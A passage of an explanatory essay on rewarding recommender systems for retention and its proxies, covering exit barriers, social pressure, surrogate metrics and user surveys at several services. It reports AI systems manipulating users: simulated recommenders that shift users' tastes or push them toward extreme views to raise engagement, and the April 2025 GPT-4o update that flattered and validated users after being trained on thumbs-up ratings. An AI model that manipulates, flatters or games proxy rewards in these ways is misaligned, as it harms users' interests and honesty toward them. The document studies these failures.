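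An operator can also make leaving harder. Suppose the invented platform runs Policy B and adds a cancellation process so tedious that half of the users who would have left each week stay. Departure rates fall to 2% for easy-to-please users and 5% for hard-to-please ones, so the steady state grows from 1,400 users to 2,800. With the same recommender, weekly retention rises to 97.1%, which is higher than under C, while average satisfaction stays at 0.71.

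Measuring visits would help identify some users who stay with a service without being better off, because people who fail to cancel a subscription may stop opening the app. It would not identify people who stay to avoid losing their playlists or message histories, since they keep using the service.

### Staying because others stay

Social pressure can keep people on a service they are free to leave. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) define a "product market trap" as a product that people feel pressured to use because others do, although they would prefer it did not exist. They tested for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students.

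Researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question, this time assuming that the other participants at the student's university would also receive offers to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to receive, for all participants at their university to deactivate together. Students were told that their answers could lead to real offers, so they had a reason to answer truthfully.

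| Average value to current users of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| Some others leave | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to leave on their own but would pay $24 to have everyone leave together. Among users who wanted the platform deactivated for their whole network, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying. It was the main reason for 40% of them on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. By comparison, only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without a maps app, which has no social side.

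*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that TikTok and Instagram made the college students it studied worse off overall, even though standard measures of what users would pay for access suggest the opposite. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on having the platform on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. People who did not use the platforms were more hostile to them, and including them raised the average amount students would pay for a joint deactivation to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Students at American colleges may be unusually exposed to pressure to use the platforms, and a four-week break on one campus differs from a world without them.

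These results pose a problem for any reward based on an individual's returns. A student who opens Instagram to avoid being left out is making a sensible decision, given what everyone else is doing. The pressure lasts as long as the student's friends keep using the app, so Agarwal and colleagues' method would probably count it as usefulness. A recommender that brings more of those friends back raises its reward directly and may also increase the pressure on the student to return.

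### Users who become easier to please

Retention can also rise because users' tastes change. The three-policy example assumes that users never change type. Suppose instead that, under Policy B, 5% of hard-to-please users become easy to please each week. The steady state then has about 1,333 easy-to-please users and 267 hard-to-please ones. Weekly retention rises from 94.3% to 95% and average satisfaction from 0.71 to 0.75, although the policy treats each type as before. A user who has lost interest in everything except celebrity gossip now counts as a satisfied user who stays, just like one who has learned to enjoy jazz, but may be less grateful for the change.

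Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender with an incentive to change users' preferences. They represented each user's taste as a point on a circle and started all users close together. Users in certain regions of the circle chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also gradually adopted tastes that suited what they were recommended.

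The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to plan ahead using reinforcement learning. They measured engagement by how well the items each user chose matched that user's tastes at the time. They then scored the same choices against the user's initial tastes, and against the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
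|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead earned the most engagement, but it did so by shifting users' tastes until what they chose had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The recommender without foresight shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. Krueger and colleagues' remedy of keeping a learner from taking the future into account would therefore reduce this problem but not remove it.

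The penalised version added the scores in the last two columns to its reward, with equal weight on all three. If $x_t$ is the item a user chooses at step $t$ and $u_t$ describes the user's current tastes, the reward is

$$x_t^\top u_t + x_t^\top u_0 + x_t^\top u_t^{\text{random}},$$

where $u_0$ describes the initial tastes and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ those under random recommendations. This kept tastes much closer to where they began and cut engagement by 30% compared with planning ahead without the penalty. The improvement in the last two columns is unsurprising, because they were now part of the reward. It is more encouraging that a recommender trained on a user model learned from logged data did nearly as well. On a live service, an operator could not observe tastes directly and would have to rely on such a model.

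Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they do not claim that real services offer the same opportunity. They also recognise that the penalty discourages changes in taste that users would welcome, since it favours their old tastes over new ones.

Users could not leave that simulation, but they could in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022). Sparr gave each simulated user a political position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Content close to a user's view drew them towards it, while content far from their view pushed them away. Users became less satisfied when they did not click recommended items, and they might leave once their satisfaction fell far enough. Sparr tested several recommenders on 1,000 users, with up to 500 recommendations each.

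| Recommender | Share of items clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule (find what the user clicks and repeat it) | 61% | 20% |
| Trained on all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Trained only on clicks on extreme content | 59% | 18% |
| Trained only on clicks on moderate content | 51% | 23% |

The recommender trained on extreme content moved most remaining users close to −0.8 or 0.8. It first showed people with moderate views content they already liked, then offered extreme content once they were engaged. It still lost fewer users than the simple rule, so an operator who looked only at clicks and departures would have seen little to worry about. Almost half of the users near the political centre left, but this is hard to see in the overall figure because most users started elsewhere.

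Sparr explicitly rewarded this recommender for clicks on extreme content, so the experiment does not show that a retention reward alone would polarise users. The recommender that was trained on all clicks, and penalised one point each time a user left, mostly gathered users around the two positions that were already most common. Under the simulation's assumptions, a recommender can retain users well even as their beliefs change drastically.

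### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Chatbots can also please people without helping them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

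OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers found the model slightly "off", but the company went ahead with the release after good results in A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product.

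OpenAI blamed ratings of individual answers and did not make clear in these statements whether return rates also counted in the update's favour. The case is direct evidence about approval ratings, but only indirect evidence about retention. Return rates measured over several months might have exposed the problem, or they might have hidden it because people came back more often to a chatbot that flattered them.

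### Rewarding people for stopping

If some returns are unwanted, a designer can reward the recommender for letting people stop. The mildest version is to insert breaks into the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues model a break as an item that has little value, doesn't tempt the impulsive self, and doesn't satisfy any wish for more content. They prove that a random mixture of items behaves like a single kind of content with the average $p$, $q$ and $\bar v$.

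In the earlier example with $p = 0.9$, suppose one item in ten is a break with $p = 0$, $\bar v = 0$ and $q = 1$. Sessions shorten from 19 items to about 15, and the user's net benefit rises from 1 to 4.6. If the other content has no moreishness, the same breaks lower the net benefit from 10 to 8.9, because the user didn't need the interruption. A designer would therefore want to show breaks mainly to people who have trouble stopping. Their reactions to breaks can help identify them, since someone who often leaves as soon as a break appears had probably already had enough.

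Suggesting breaks may benefit even an operator that cares only about use. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users who lose interest during long periods of consumption and visit less often when recommendations are not valuable enough. If their interest recovers during a pause, ending a session early can lead to more visits later. But such an operator has no commercial reason to add breaks that don't increase use.

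In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) describe a recommender with two bandit modules, one of which is rewarded when users disengage. PutIn earns a point when a user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. PutOut earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use.

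They tested the design on simulated users who combine habit with planning. A user values action $a$ in state $s$ at

$$Q(s,a) = \beta\, Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a) + (1-\beta)\, Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a),$$

so a lower $\beta$ means a more habitual user. Short sessions do little harm, but each has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can have bad after-effects. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user, and compared their design with a recommender in which both modules sought engagement.

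With the engagement-seeking recommender, most users for whom nearly all content was addictive came to choose short-term rewards over their well-being. Users for whom little content was addictive gradually left the platform. Few users of either kind settled into a balance of social media and healthier activities. Adding PutOut made balance more common, but over time many users stopped using the platform entirely, which would be a serious problem for an operator. Slowing PutIn's learning helped because it gave PutOut time to adapt. Balance was most stable when the researchers updated both modules after every interaction, regardless of which one had acted. They report that this version reduced addictive behaviour without sacrificing engagement. They have not tested it on real people, and some users remained addicted under difficult conditions.

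Another option is to let users set their own limits on use and reward the recommender for keeping within them. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggest that many people would set such limits, but an operator paid by advertisers would have to accept a fall in use of perhaps 16%.

A reward for stopping can also reward the recommender for driving users away because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a user who avoids the platform altogether has no regretted use. Suppose the recommender earns one point for each week in which a user stays within a self-chosen limit, with a weekly discount factor of 0.95. Someone who stays on the platform and keeps to the limit in 70% of weeks brings in 14 points, while someone who has left never exceeds the limit and brings in 20. The designer can prevent this by awarding the point only in weeks when the user opens the app at least once,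 but then the recommender earns nothing when a user takes a whole week off, even if the user wanted to.

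## Quick signals that stand in for retention

Many services judge their recommenders by retention but train them on short-term signals such as clicks and plays. As early as 2015, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described A/B tests at Netflix aimed at member retention and medium-term engagement. Recommendation models usually learn from short-term signals because, as Steck and colleagues explain, the long-term satisfaction that Netflix wants is subjective and hard to measure.

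Retention gives a model very little to learn from. A monthly subscriber who sees 60 recommendations a day reacts to about 1,800 of them in a month but decides only once whether to renew. Most renewals are also weak evidence of quality, since a contented subscriber will renew whether this month's picks were good or excellent.

The effects are also small. Suppose a new policy raises next-day retention from 70% to 70.05%, about the gain Kuaishou saw from rewarding short return times. An A/B test would need about 13 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few teams could run a test that large for every adjustment to a reward.

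Visiting habits also change slowly. Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google followed 2 million occasional visitors to a platform with billions of users (*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, 2022). After five months, 2.3% had become frequent visitors. When the researchers extended the window to ten months, the median time to make that change was 14 weeks.

### Predicting the long run from the first two weeks

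Operators use quick signals both to judge a policy after building it and to train the policy in the first place. Judging is the easier use. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on industry practice, defines a surrogate index as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-run signals and other facts about users. In its simplest linear form, the predicted long-run effect of a new policy is

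$$\widehat{\Delta Y} = \sum_j \beta_j\, \Delta S_j,$$

where $\Delta S_j$ is the policy's early effect on signal $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight that past data give to that signal. An autosurrogate uses an early measurement of the long-run outcome itself. If a policy raises visits by 0.2% in the first two weeks, and such effects have usually grown by half over time, the estimate is 0.3%.

Netflix has tested this method on its own past A/B tests. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data from 1,098 test arms in 200 tests to predict the effects measured at day 63. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the later measurements about 95% of the time. But they identified only 65% to 79% of the arms that had a significant positive effect at day 63.

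These figures are compatible because most changes to a mature product have no clear effect. If 100 of 1,000 arms are real improvements and the early prediction misses 30 of them, it still agrees with the later result on 97% of arms, provided it makes no other mistakes. An operator that relied on the prediction would rarely launch something harmful, but it would discard a fair number of good ideas.

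This was also a favourable case, since the early signal and the late outcome were the same quantity measured at different times. A click is less closely related to a renewal than those two measurements were to each other. The tests also covered only how well an early measurement forecasts the effect of policies that engineers had already built, so we don't know from them what would happen if Netflix trained a policy to increase that measurement.

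### Refining a proxy by experiment

Training on a quick signal takes more trial and error. Steck and colleagues describe improving both the models and the metrics through a series of online tests and offline analyses. A round starts with a hypothesis, such as that finishing a series quickly is a better sign of enjoyment than starting one. The engineers turn the hypothesis into a new proxy reward, retrain the policy on it, and compare the new policy with the old one in an A/B test. They keep the new proxy if the long-term measures improve, and otherwise revise the hypothesis.

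The more informative signals often take weeks to arrive. A member may need a month to finish a ten-episode series, and the engineers will want to retrain the policy before then. Netflix therefore includes predictions of later outcomes in the reward. If a member has watched two episodes, and 60% of similar members went on to finish, the reward can count 0.6 of a completion straight away. The model that makes this prediction can use everything the member did after the recommendation, which was not available when the policy chose what to show. But its errors become part of the reward, so a model that overestimates how many people finish crime dramas will train the policy to recommend too many of them.

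The A/B test at the end of the loop is essential because a model that scores better on historical data often doesn't do better with real users. At Netflix, some deep-learning models made significant gains on past data that disappeared once members used them. In rare cases, the new model performed worse than the one it was meant to replace. Small changes in how the engineers defined the short-term goal could also change the recommendations greatly.

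The loop can run only as fast as engineers can build new rewards. At Pinterest, changing a reward's definition once meant recomputing large tables of user actions, and a new idea took about three weeks to reach an experiment. Wang and colleagues there cut this to about two days by storing each user's actions in order and calculating the reward during training. Fast iteration also carries a risk, because a team that tries fifty proxies and keeps the one with the best early figures will sometimes pick one that did well by chance.

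### Google's search for useful behaviour

Designers can search their logs for behaviour that precedes more frequent visits. Wang and colleagues at Google divided 20 weeks of logs into two-week periods. For each person who visited only occasionally at the start, they measured the variety of topics consumed, repeated viewing, the share of items the person mostly finished or spent a long time on, the share of topics the person kept returning to, and the time between visits to particular pages. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from the first four weeks who would be a frequent visitor at the end.

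The model reached an AUC of 0.69 on people it had not seen. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who became a frequent visitor above one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Part of the model's score came from differences in how much people already used the platform. When the researchers compared people only within groups that had similar early consumption, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.63. Variety of topics and the time between visits to the home page stayed near the top of the list of signals in most of these groups.

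The researchers measured variety by entropy. If a share $p_i$ of a user's recent items comes from topic $i$, then

$$D = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

which is zero when everything comes from one topic and rises as consumption spreads out. When the user consumes a recommended item, the system multiplies its normal reward by

$$e^{5(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})}.$$

If a user has ten recent items, eight about football and two about cooking, an astronomy item raises $D$ from 0.50 to 0.76, which multiplies the item's reward by about 3.7. Another football item lowers $D$ slightly, which multiplies its reward by 0.88. For a user with a hundred recent items in the same proportions, the astronomy item's reward would be multiplied by only 1.3. The incentive to broaden tastes is therefore strongest for users with little history, whom the system also knows least about.

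The home-page signal works like a rougher version of Kuaishou's return-time reward. An item's reward is 11 times its normal value if the user consumes the item, then returns to the home page within a set time and finds something else worth consuming.

In live tests, both changes increased how often people visited. The gain from variety grew during the test, as one would expect if people were gradually finding new interests. The gain from the home-page reward came mostly from people who had been visiting rarely. The researchers show the size of these gains only in charts, which makes them difficult to compare with other services' results.

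Wang and colleagues argue that a signal that predicts well across different groups of users is more likely to cause frequent visits. This is a reasonable way to discard flukes, but it cannot rule out a common cause present in every group. People with more free time may explore more topics and visit more often, however much they used the platform at the start, so the live tests are much stronger evidence than the screening.

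### Pinterest's screening and its live tests

Wang and colleagues at Pinterest ran a similar search with a shorter horizon. They looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and asked which behaviour on a given day preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these people made that change. They began with 174 measurements and combined them into about a thousand candidate signals.

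Raw counts were misleading because someone who sees more items has more chances to take any action. The researchers therefore divided each count by the number of items shown and compared the result with the same person's usual rate. Suppose someone normally sees 100 items a day and clicks on 5, but one day sees 500 and clicks on 10. Their clicks have doubled, but their click rate has fallen from 5% to 2%.

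With this correction, clicks and light engagement with many categories, which had seemed to be good signs, were associated with a lower chance of sustained activity. Saves, exploration of related items, and deep engagement across different categories remained good signs.

This makes Google's variety reward look less straightforward, because a user can raise the entropy of their history by consuming one item from each of many topics without caring about any of them. In Pinterest's data, that pattern is associated with shallow browsing. The two studies used different services and measures, so their results do not contradict each other, but a designer could not safely copy the reward from one service to the other.

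Pinterest's reward for deeper sessions gives an item credit for what the user does afterwards:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-1} r_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the user's $i$-th later action, such as saving or downloading another item. With a discount of 0.9, a save on the next step and a download on the fifth, each worth 1, give the original item a reward of 1.66. Another reward encourages new interests by counting an item double in training when a user engages with it and it is unlike all of their known interests.

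On the home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots increased "successful sessions" by 0.36%, and weekly active users rose by 0.1%. The reward for new interests increased successful sessions by 0.1%, saves by 0.42%, and the share of weekly active users with two or more new interests by 0.18%. In notifications, the deeper-session reward increased weekly active users by about 0.11%.

A session counts as successful if the user takes at least one action from a list that includes saves and downloads. A policy rewarded for saves and downloads is almost certain to do well on this metric, so the rise in weekly active users is the more convincing result.

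The researchers support the deeper-session reward with a chain of observations. After saving and opening an item on the home feed, users viewed 7.8 more screens on average before leaving, compared with 4.45 from the home feed in general. After sessions longer than five minutes, the median user came back about 2.2 hours sooner than after shorter ones. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is observational. Enthusiasts probably save more, stay longer and come back sooner whatever Pinterest shows them, and that alone could explain each observation. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a longer session can also be a worse one.

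Pinterest had earlier used a more specific signal in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, counting only returns to items a user had saved. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, reports that Spotify researchers have tested systems that use early signals to estimate whether someone will keep listening to a newly discovered podcast over two months. Continued listening is easier to attribute to a recommendation than retention is, because it concerns one show. Using it as the target would also reward recommendations that start a lasting habit over those that get a single click. But someone who keeps up with one podcast may still be dissatisfied with the rest of the service.

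### What a search for growing use can miss

Google and Pinterest both looked for signs that occasional visitors would become frequent ones. Neither company's target separates people who leave from people who still visit occasionally. In Pinterest's data, someone who is active two days a week and someone who never comes back both count as failures. A signal can therefore rank highly because it predicts who will become a frequent visitor, even if it doesn't predict who will leave.

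People who stay for a long time are also an unusual group to learn from. Of the 80 people who join the invented platform in a given week, about 18 easy-to-please users and 5 hard-to-please users remain after 20 weeks under Policy B, compared with 18 and zero under Policy A. An analyst who looked for behaviour typical of long-standing users would learn mostly how easy-to-please users behave, and under Policy A would learn only that. A recommender trained on the resulting proxy would then suit those users even better.

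A designer could reduce this problem by predicting departure directly and by checking that a signal works for people who joined recently and people with unusual tastes. Checking this takes more data because these people have shorter histories.

### Asking users instead of watching them

Behaviour may not show whether someone valued an item, so some designers ask users directly. Christakopoulou and colleagues used surveys in which people rated items they had consumed. Because people rate only a tiny fraction of what they see, the researchers trained a second model to predict the missing ratings and added its predictions to the recommender's reward.

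Most such surveys ask people about a past experience, but *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, asked what they expected to do in the future. Immediately after a video, an on-screen panel asked how likely or unlikely the user was to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The panel appeared at random places in the feed, whether the user had watched the video or skipped it, and the user could decline to answer. The study collected 63,708 responses from 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

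Other users saw one of two more familiar questions. "Was this video worth your time?" received 76,263 responses, and a question about how well the video matched the user's interests received 58,872. Across users' average answers for each type of content, the new question had a correlation of 0.63 with the question about time and 0.58 with the one about interests. These correlations are high enough to suggest that the three questions measure related things, but the questions are not interchangeable.

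People's reasons for returning apparently depend on the subject of the video. For videos about learning, motivation or do-it-yourself projects, the intention to return was more closely related to whether the video was worth the time (0.69) than to interests (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, the relationship with interests was stronger (0.65, compared with 0.51).

Bakhshi and colleagues then tested whether the survey answers predict behaviour. They first built a model of next-day return using 28 days of past activity, same-day activity, reactions to the video, facts about the video, and demographic details. A user counted as returning only after watching more than a minimal amount. They then added each survey answer to the model in turn.

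| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Intention to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

The answer to one question about a single video improved the model's accuracy by five percentage points, a large gain for a model that already had a month of behaviour data. The other two questions made no significant difference. For users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment.

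This result favours the new question partly by design, since both the question and the model's prediction are about whether people will return. People know their plans for tomorrow, so someone about to go on holiday may answer "unlikely" after a video they loved. The question about time could be a better measure of whether the service benefits people, even though it adds nothing to a forecast of their return.

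### From survey answers to a live ranking

A survey reaches few of the videos a platform shows, so Meta's researchers trained a simple model to estimate the probability $\hat p$ of a favourable answer for any user and video. "Likely" and "very likely" counted as favourable, "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as unfavourable, and the model ignored neutral answers because they made it less accurate. The system then adjusts each video's ranking score:

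$$\text{adjustment} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76,\\ -\beta\,(0.38-\hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the changes. Bakhshi and colleagues chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of the videos above it would get a favourable answer, and the lower one so that 60% of the videos below it would get an unfavourable answer. The user might therefore have been glad to see more of about four in ten demoted videos. The adjustment does nothing for a hard-to-please user whose predictions all lie between the thresholds.

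Replacing survey answers with a model's estimates may also lose some of the survey's value. The answers improved the forecast so much because they shared little information with clicks, likes and other reactions. But the production model has to estimate the answers largely from predicted reactions, past interactions and facts about the video, so it can recover only what those inputs reveal about people's intentions.

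The researchers ran the new ranking for 14 days in an A/B test on a large social media platform.

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | 0.004% to 0.056% |
| Likes | +0.169% | 0.069% to 0.269% |
| Communication between users | +0.052% | 0.013% to 0.091% |
| Skipped videos | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |
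| Other negative feedback | −1.527% | −1.622% to −1.432% |
| Content that users reported | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |

Sessions rose by about one in 3,300, and the interval almost includes zero. Like app opens at Kuaishou, sessions can also rise without an increase in next-day return, the outcome the survey predicted. The falls in complaints are far larger and more certain. On this evidence, the new ranking did more to remove videos people objected to than to bring people back.

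Bakhshi and colleagues state that a next-day forecast and a 14-day test cannot establish long-run value to users. The survey also records the reaction to a single video, so it can miss a session that is tedious overall even though each video is acceptable.

When dissatisfied users can leave a service, the more serious limit of a survey is that it reaches only those who stayed. The researchers weighted the responses to correct for differences between people who answer surveys and people who ignore them, but weighting current users' responses cannot supply the answers of users who have already left. Under Policy A on the invented platform, hard-to-please users are half of those who join but would supply about 7% of the answers.

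Even a perfect forecast of retention would have the same weaknesses as retention itself. If every user on the invented platform correctly said whether they would be back next week, an operator who relied on their answers would still choose Policy C.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad reward

Designers choose a proxy because it predicted retention in past data. But training a recommender on the proxy changes the user behaviour that the prediction relied on, so the proxy may stop predicting retention.

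Suppose a service has equal numbers of devoted and casual users. Devoted users save an item on 80% of days and return the next day 90% of the time. Casual users save on 20% of days and return 50% of the time. In the logs, users return after 82% of days with a save and 58% of days without one, so saves look like a good proxy for retention, even though saving has no effect on whether anyone comes back.

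Now a new policy favours items that people save by reflex, and both groups save on 90% of days. The old relationship between saving and retention predicts that next-day retention will rise from 70% to 79.6%. It stays at 70%, because the policy makes people save more without making them more devoted. If the new items are also slightly less enjoyable, retention falls while saves reach a record high.

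Comparing similar users, as Google did, or comparing each user with their own past, as Pinterest did, removes some of this error. Neither method can remove error from temporary causes. For example, someone planning a wedding will save more items and visit more often than usual for a few months, and a recommender cannot prolong that period by encouraging more saves.

The surrogate index, $\sum_j \beta_j \Delta S_j$, correctly predicts a policy's long-run effect only if the weights describe how long-run outcomes change when a policy moves the signals, and only if the policy affects those outcomes through the signals alone. A change that raises both clicks and distrust violates the second condition if the index includes clicks but no measure of distrust. Old A/B tests are a better source of weights than ordinary logs because a policy moved the signals in those tests, but they cover only the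 kinds of change that engineers have tried before.

The relationship between a proxy and satisfaction can also hold over the range in the logs but fail outside it. Steck and colleagues give this as one reason that powerful models had trouble at Netflix. A simple model trained on plays may not be able to push plays far beyond their usual range, so the link between plays and satisfaction holds. A deep-learning model optimizes the same slightly wrong objective more accurately and can push plays into a range where the link no longer holds. A proxy that has worked for years may therefore need replacing as recommenders improve.

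Ordinary noise has a milder effect. If half of the variation in a proxy comes from real quality and half from chance, an item that scores two points above average will typically be only one point better than average. Choosing the top-scoring items still improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores. The long-run result gets worse only if the proxy favours something harmful, as click counts favour misleading titles.

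A proxy can also improve one team's figures while worsening another's. Besides hurting less active users, Pinterest's first penalty for quickly abandoned items led more people from the home feed to related items but reduced engagement elsewhere on Pinterest. A team responsible only for the home feed would have counted the change as a success.

### Accurate recommendations that become boring

A proxy can fail even when the recommender predicts every choice correctly. Samsun Knight modeled such a failure in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. According to Salvador, the model assumes that people need some exposure to a style of music or film before they appreciate it, and that their enjoyment then peaks and falls as the style becomes too familiar.

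A recommender optimized for immediate engagement makes mistakes at both ends of this curve. It stops recommending an unfamiliar style before the user has had time to like it, and it keeps recommending a favourite after the user has begun to tire of it.

An invented example shows how long the mistake can go unnoticed. A viewer gets 8 points of enjoyment from a familiar genre, and each week of watching it lowers the next week's enjoyment by half a point. An unfamiliar genre starts at 3 points and gains one each week until it reaches 9, then also falls by half a point a week.

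| Total enjoyment after | Familiar genre only | Unfamiliar genre only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8 | 3 |
| 4 weeks | 29 | 18 |
| 7 weeks | 45.5 | 42 |
| 8 weeks | 50 | 50.5 |
| 10 weeks | 57.5 | 66 |

A recommender that always picks the more enjoyable genre for the coming week would show the familiar one for ten weeks in a row, and its forecasts would be correct every time. An A/B test of the two choices would also favour the familiar genre if it lasted less than eight weeks, so a short test of the proxy against real enjoyment would not reveal the problem.

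The logs make the problem worse because a user who is mostly shown one genre mostly chooses that genre, which seems to confirm that the system was right. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. In Knight's simulations, a moderate amount of prediction error sometimes made users better off by accidentally adding variety, but too much made them worse off. An operator could get the same benefit by adding variety deliberately.

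Knight's work is theoretical and does not estimate how many people cancel a subscription out of boredom. Knight predicts that recommenders trained on short-term engagement should narrow what people see more than human editors would, and bore them sooner. Services could check this by comparing algorithmic playlists with edited ones and following listeners over time, as Knight proposes. Spotify has reported online tests of a podcast recommender in which people discovered up to 14.3% more new shows and listened outside their usual habits up to 5.4% more, but it did not test whether those listeners were less bored months later.

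Netflix has two ways of collecting evidence that its own recommendations did not produce. It adds some randomness to what members see, which Steck and colleagues found very effective in online tests, although it occasionally makes a recommendation slightly worse. It also trains on videos that members found through search. Someone who never sees documentaries on the home page may search for one, revealing a taste the recommender had missed. This second method does not make recommendations worse, but it depends on members caring enough to search, and a dissatisfied user may close the app instead.

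## Rewarding the total number of users

Retention and most of its proxies are rates, so they can rise while a service helps fewer people. The total number of users can't rise in that way, and some companies treat it as their main goal. Gizmodo reported that an internal TikTok document, obtained by The New York Times in 2021, named adding daily active users as the company's "ultimate goal". *What Makes TikTok Tick* describes the flowchart behind this goal, in which daily use depends mainly on time spent and repeat visits, and these depend largely on video quality and on interactions such as likes and comments.

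On the invented platform, rewarding the total number of users corrects the fault that favoured Policy A. Policy B scores higher because it has 1,400 users in its steady state, while A has 1,080. If the operator switches from B to A, the reward falls with each hard-to-please user who leaves.

But Policy C has 2,500 users and beats both, although it satisfies a smaller share of each type than B does.

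The reason is that the steady-state count measures retention. With 80 arrivals a week, it equals 80 times a newcomer's average stay in weeks, which is 13.5 under A, 17.5 under B and 31.25 under C. People may also stay out of habit, so longer stays don't reliably point to better recommendations, as they would in Ma's model, where people leave only because of poor recommendations or personal circumstances.

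The count also gives surprisingly heavy weight to people who were unlikely to leave. For a group with $a$ weekly arrivals and departure rate $d$, a small cut in $d$ adds users in proportion to $a/d^2$. Moving from A to B adds 320 users by cutting weekly departures among hard-to-please users from 50% to 10%, while moving from B to C adds 1,000 by cutting departures among easy-to-please users from 4% to 2%.

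Newcomers can also inflate the count. If a misleading advertisement brought in 500 people a week and they all left after one week, they would add as many users to the count as C's entire hard-to-please group.

### Daily users at OpenAI and TikTok

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is relevant to daily use as well as approval ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) cite four employees in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* who said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to this version.

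OpenAI introduced a less validating model, GPT-5, in August. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. People at OpenAI used the number of daily active users to choose between versions. This creates the same incentive as training a model directly on that number, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that OpenAI did so.

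The goal apparently influenced even TikTok's tool for limiting use. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes internal messages from a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general. The tool set a default prompt at 60 minutes a day, and in tests it reduced teenagers' average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. One employee wrote that the aim was to contribute to daily active users and retention. TikTok replied that the complaint contained cherry-picked quotations and old documents taken out of context.

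### Total satisfaction and the outside option

Counting only satisfied users, by multiplying the number of users by their average satisfaction, still favors Policy C because it has so many users. The totals are 866 for Policy A, 1,000 for B and 1,150 for C.

Population ethics has a similar problem. Average welfare rises when people below the average disappear. Maximising total welfare can mean choosing a huge population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, happier one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers respond by subtracting a fixed amount from the total for each person.

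For a recommender, that amount has a fairly natural meaning, because someone who leaves an app goes on to do something else. The operator can subtract the user's outside option $w$, on the same scale as satisfaction:

$$\sum_k N_k(s_k-w).$$

With $w=0.3$, a service has to satisfy a user more than 30% of the time before that user adds anything to the reward.

| Policy | Easy-to-please users | Hard-to-please users | Total |
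|---|---|---|---|
| A | 550 | −8 | 542 |
| B | 500 | 80 | 580 |
| C | 400 | 0 | 400 |

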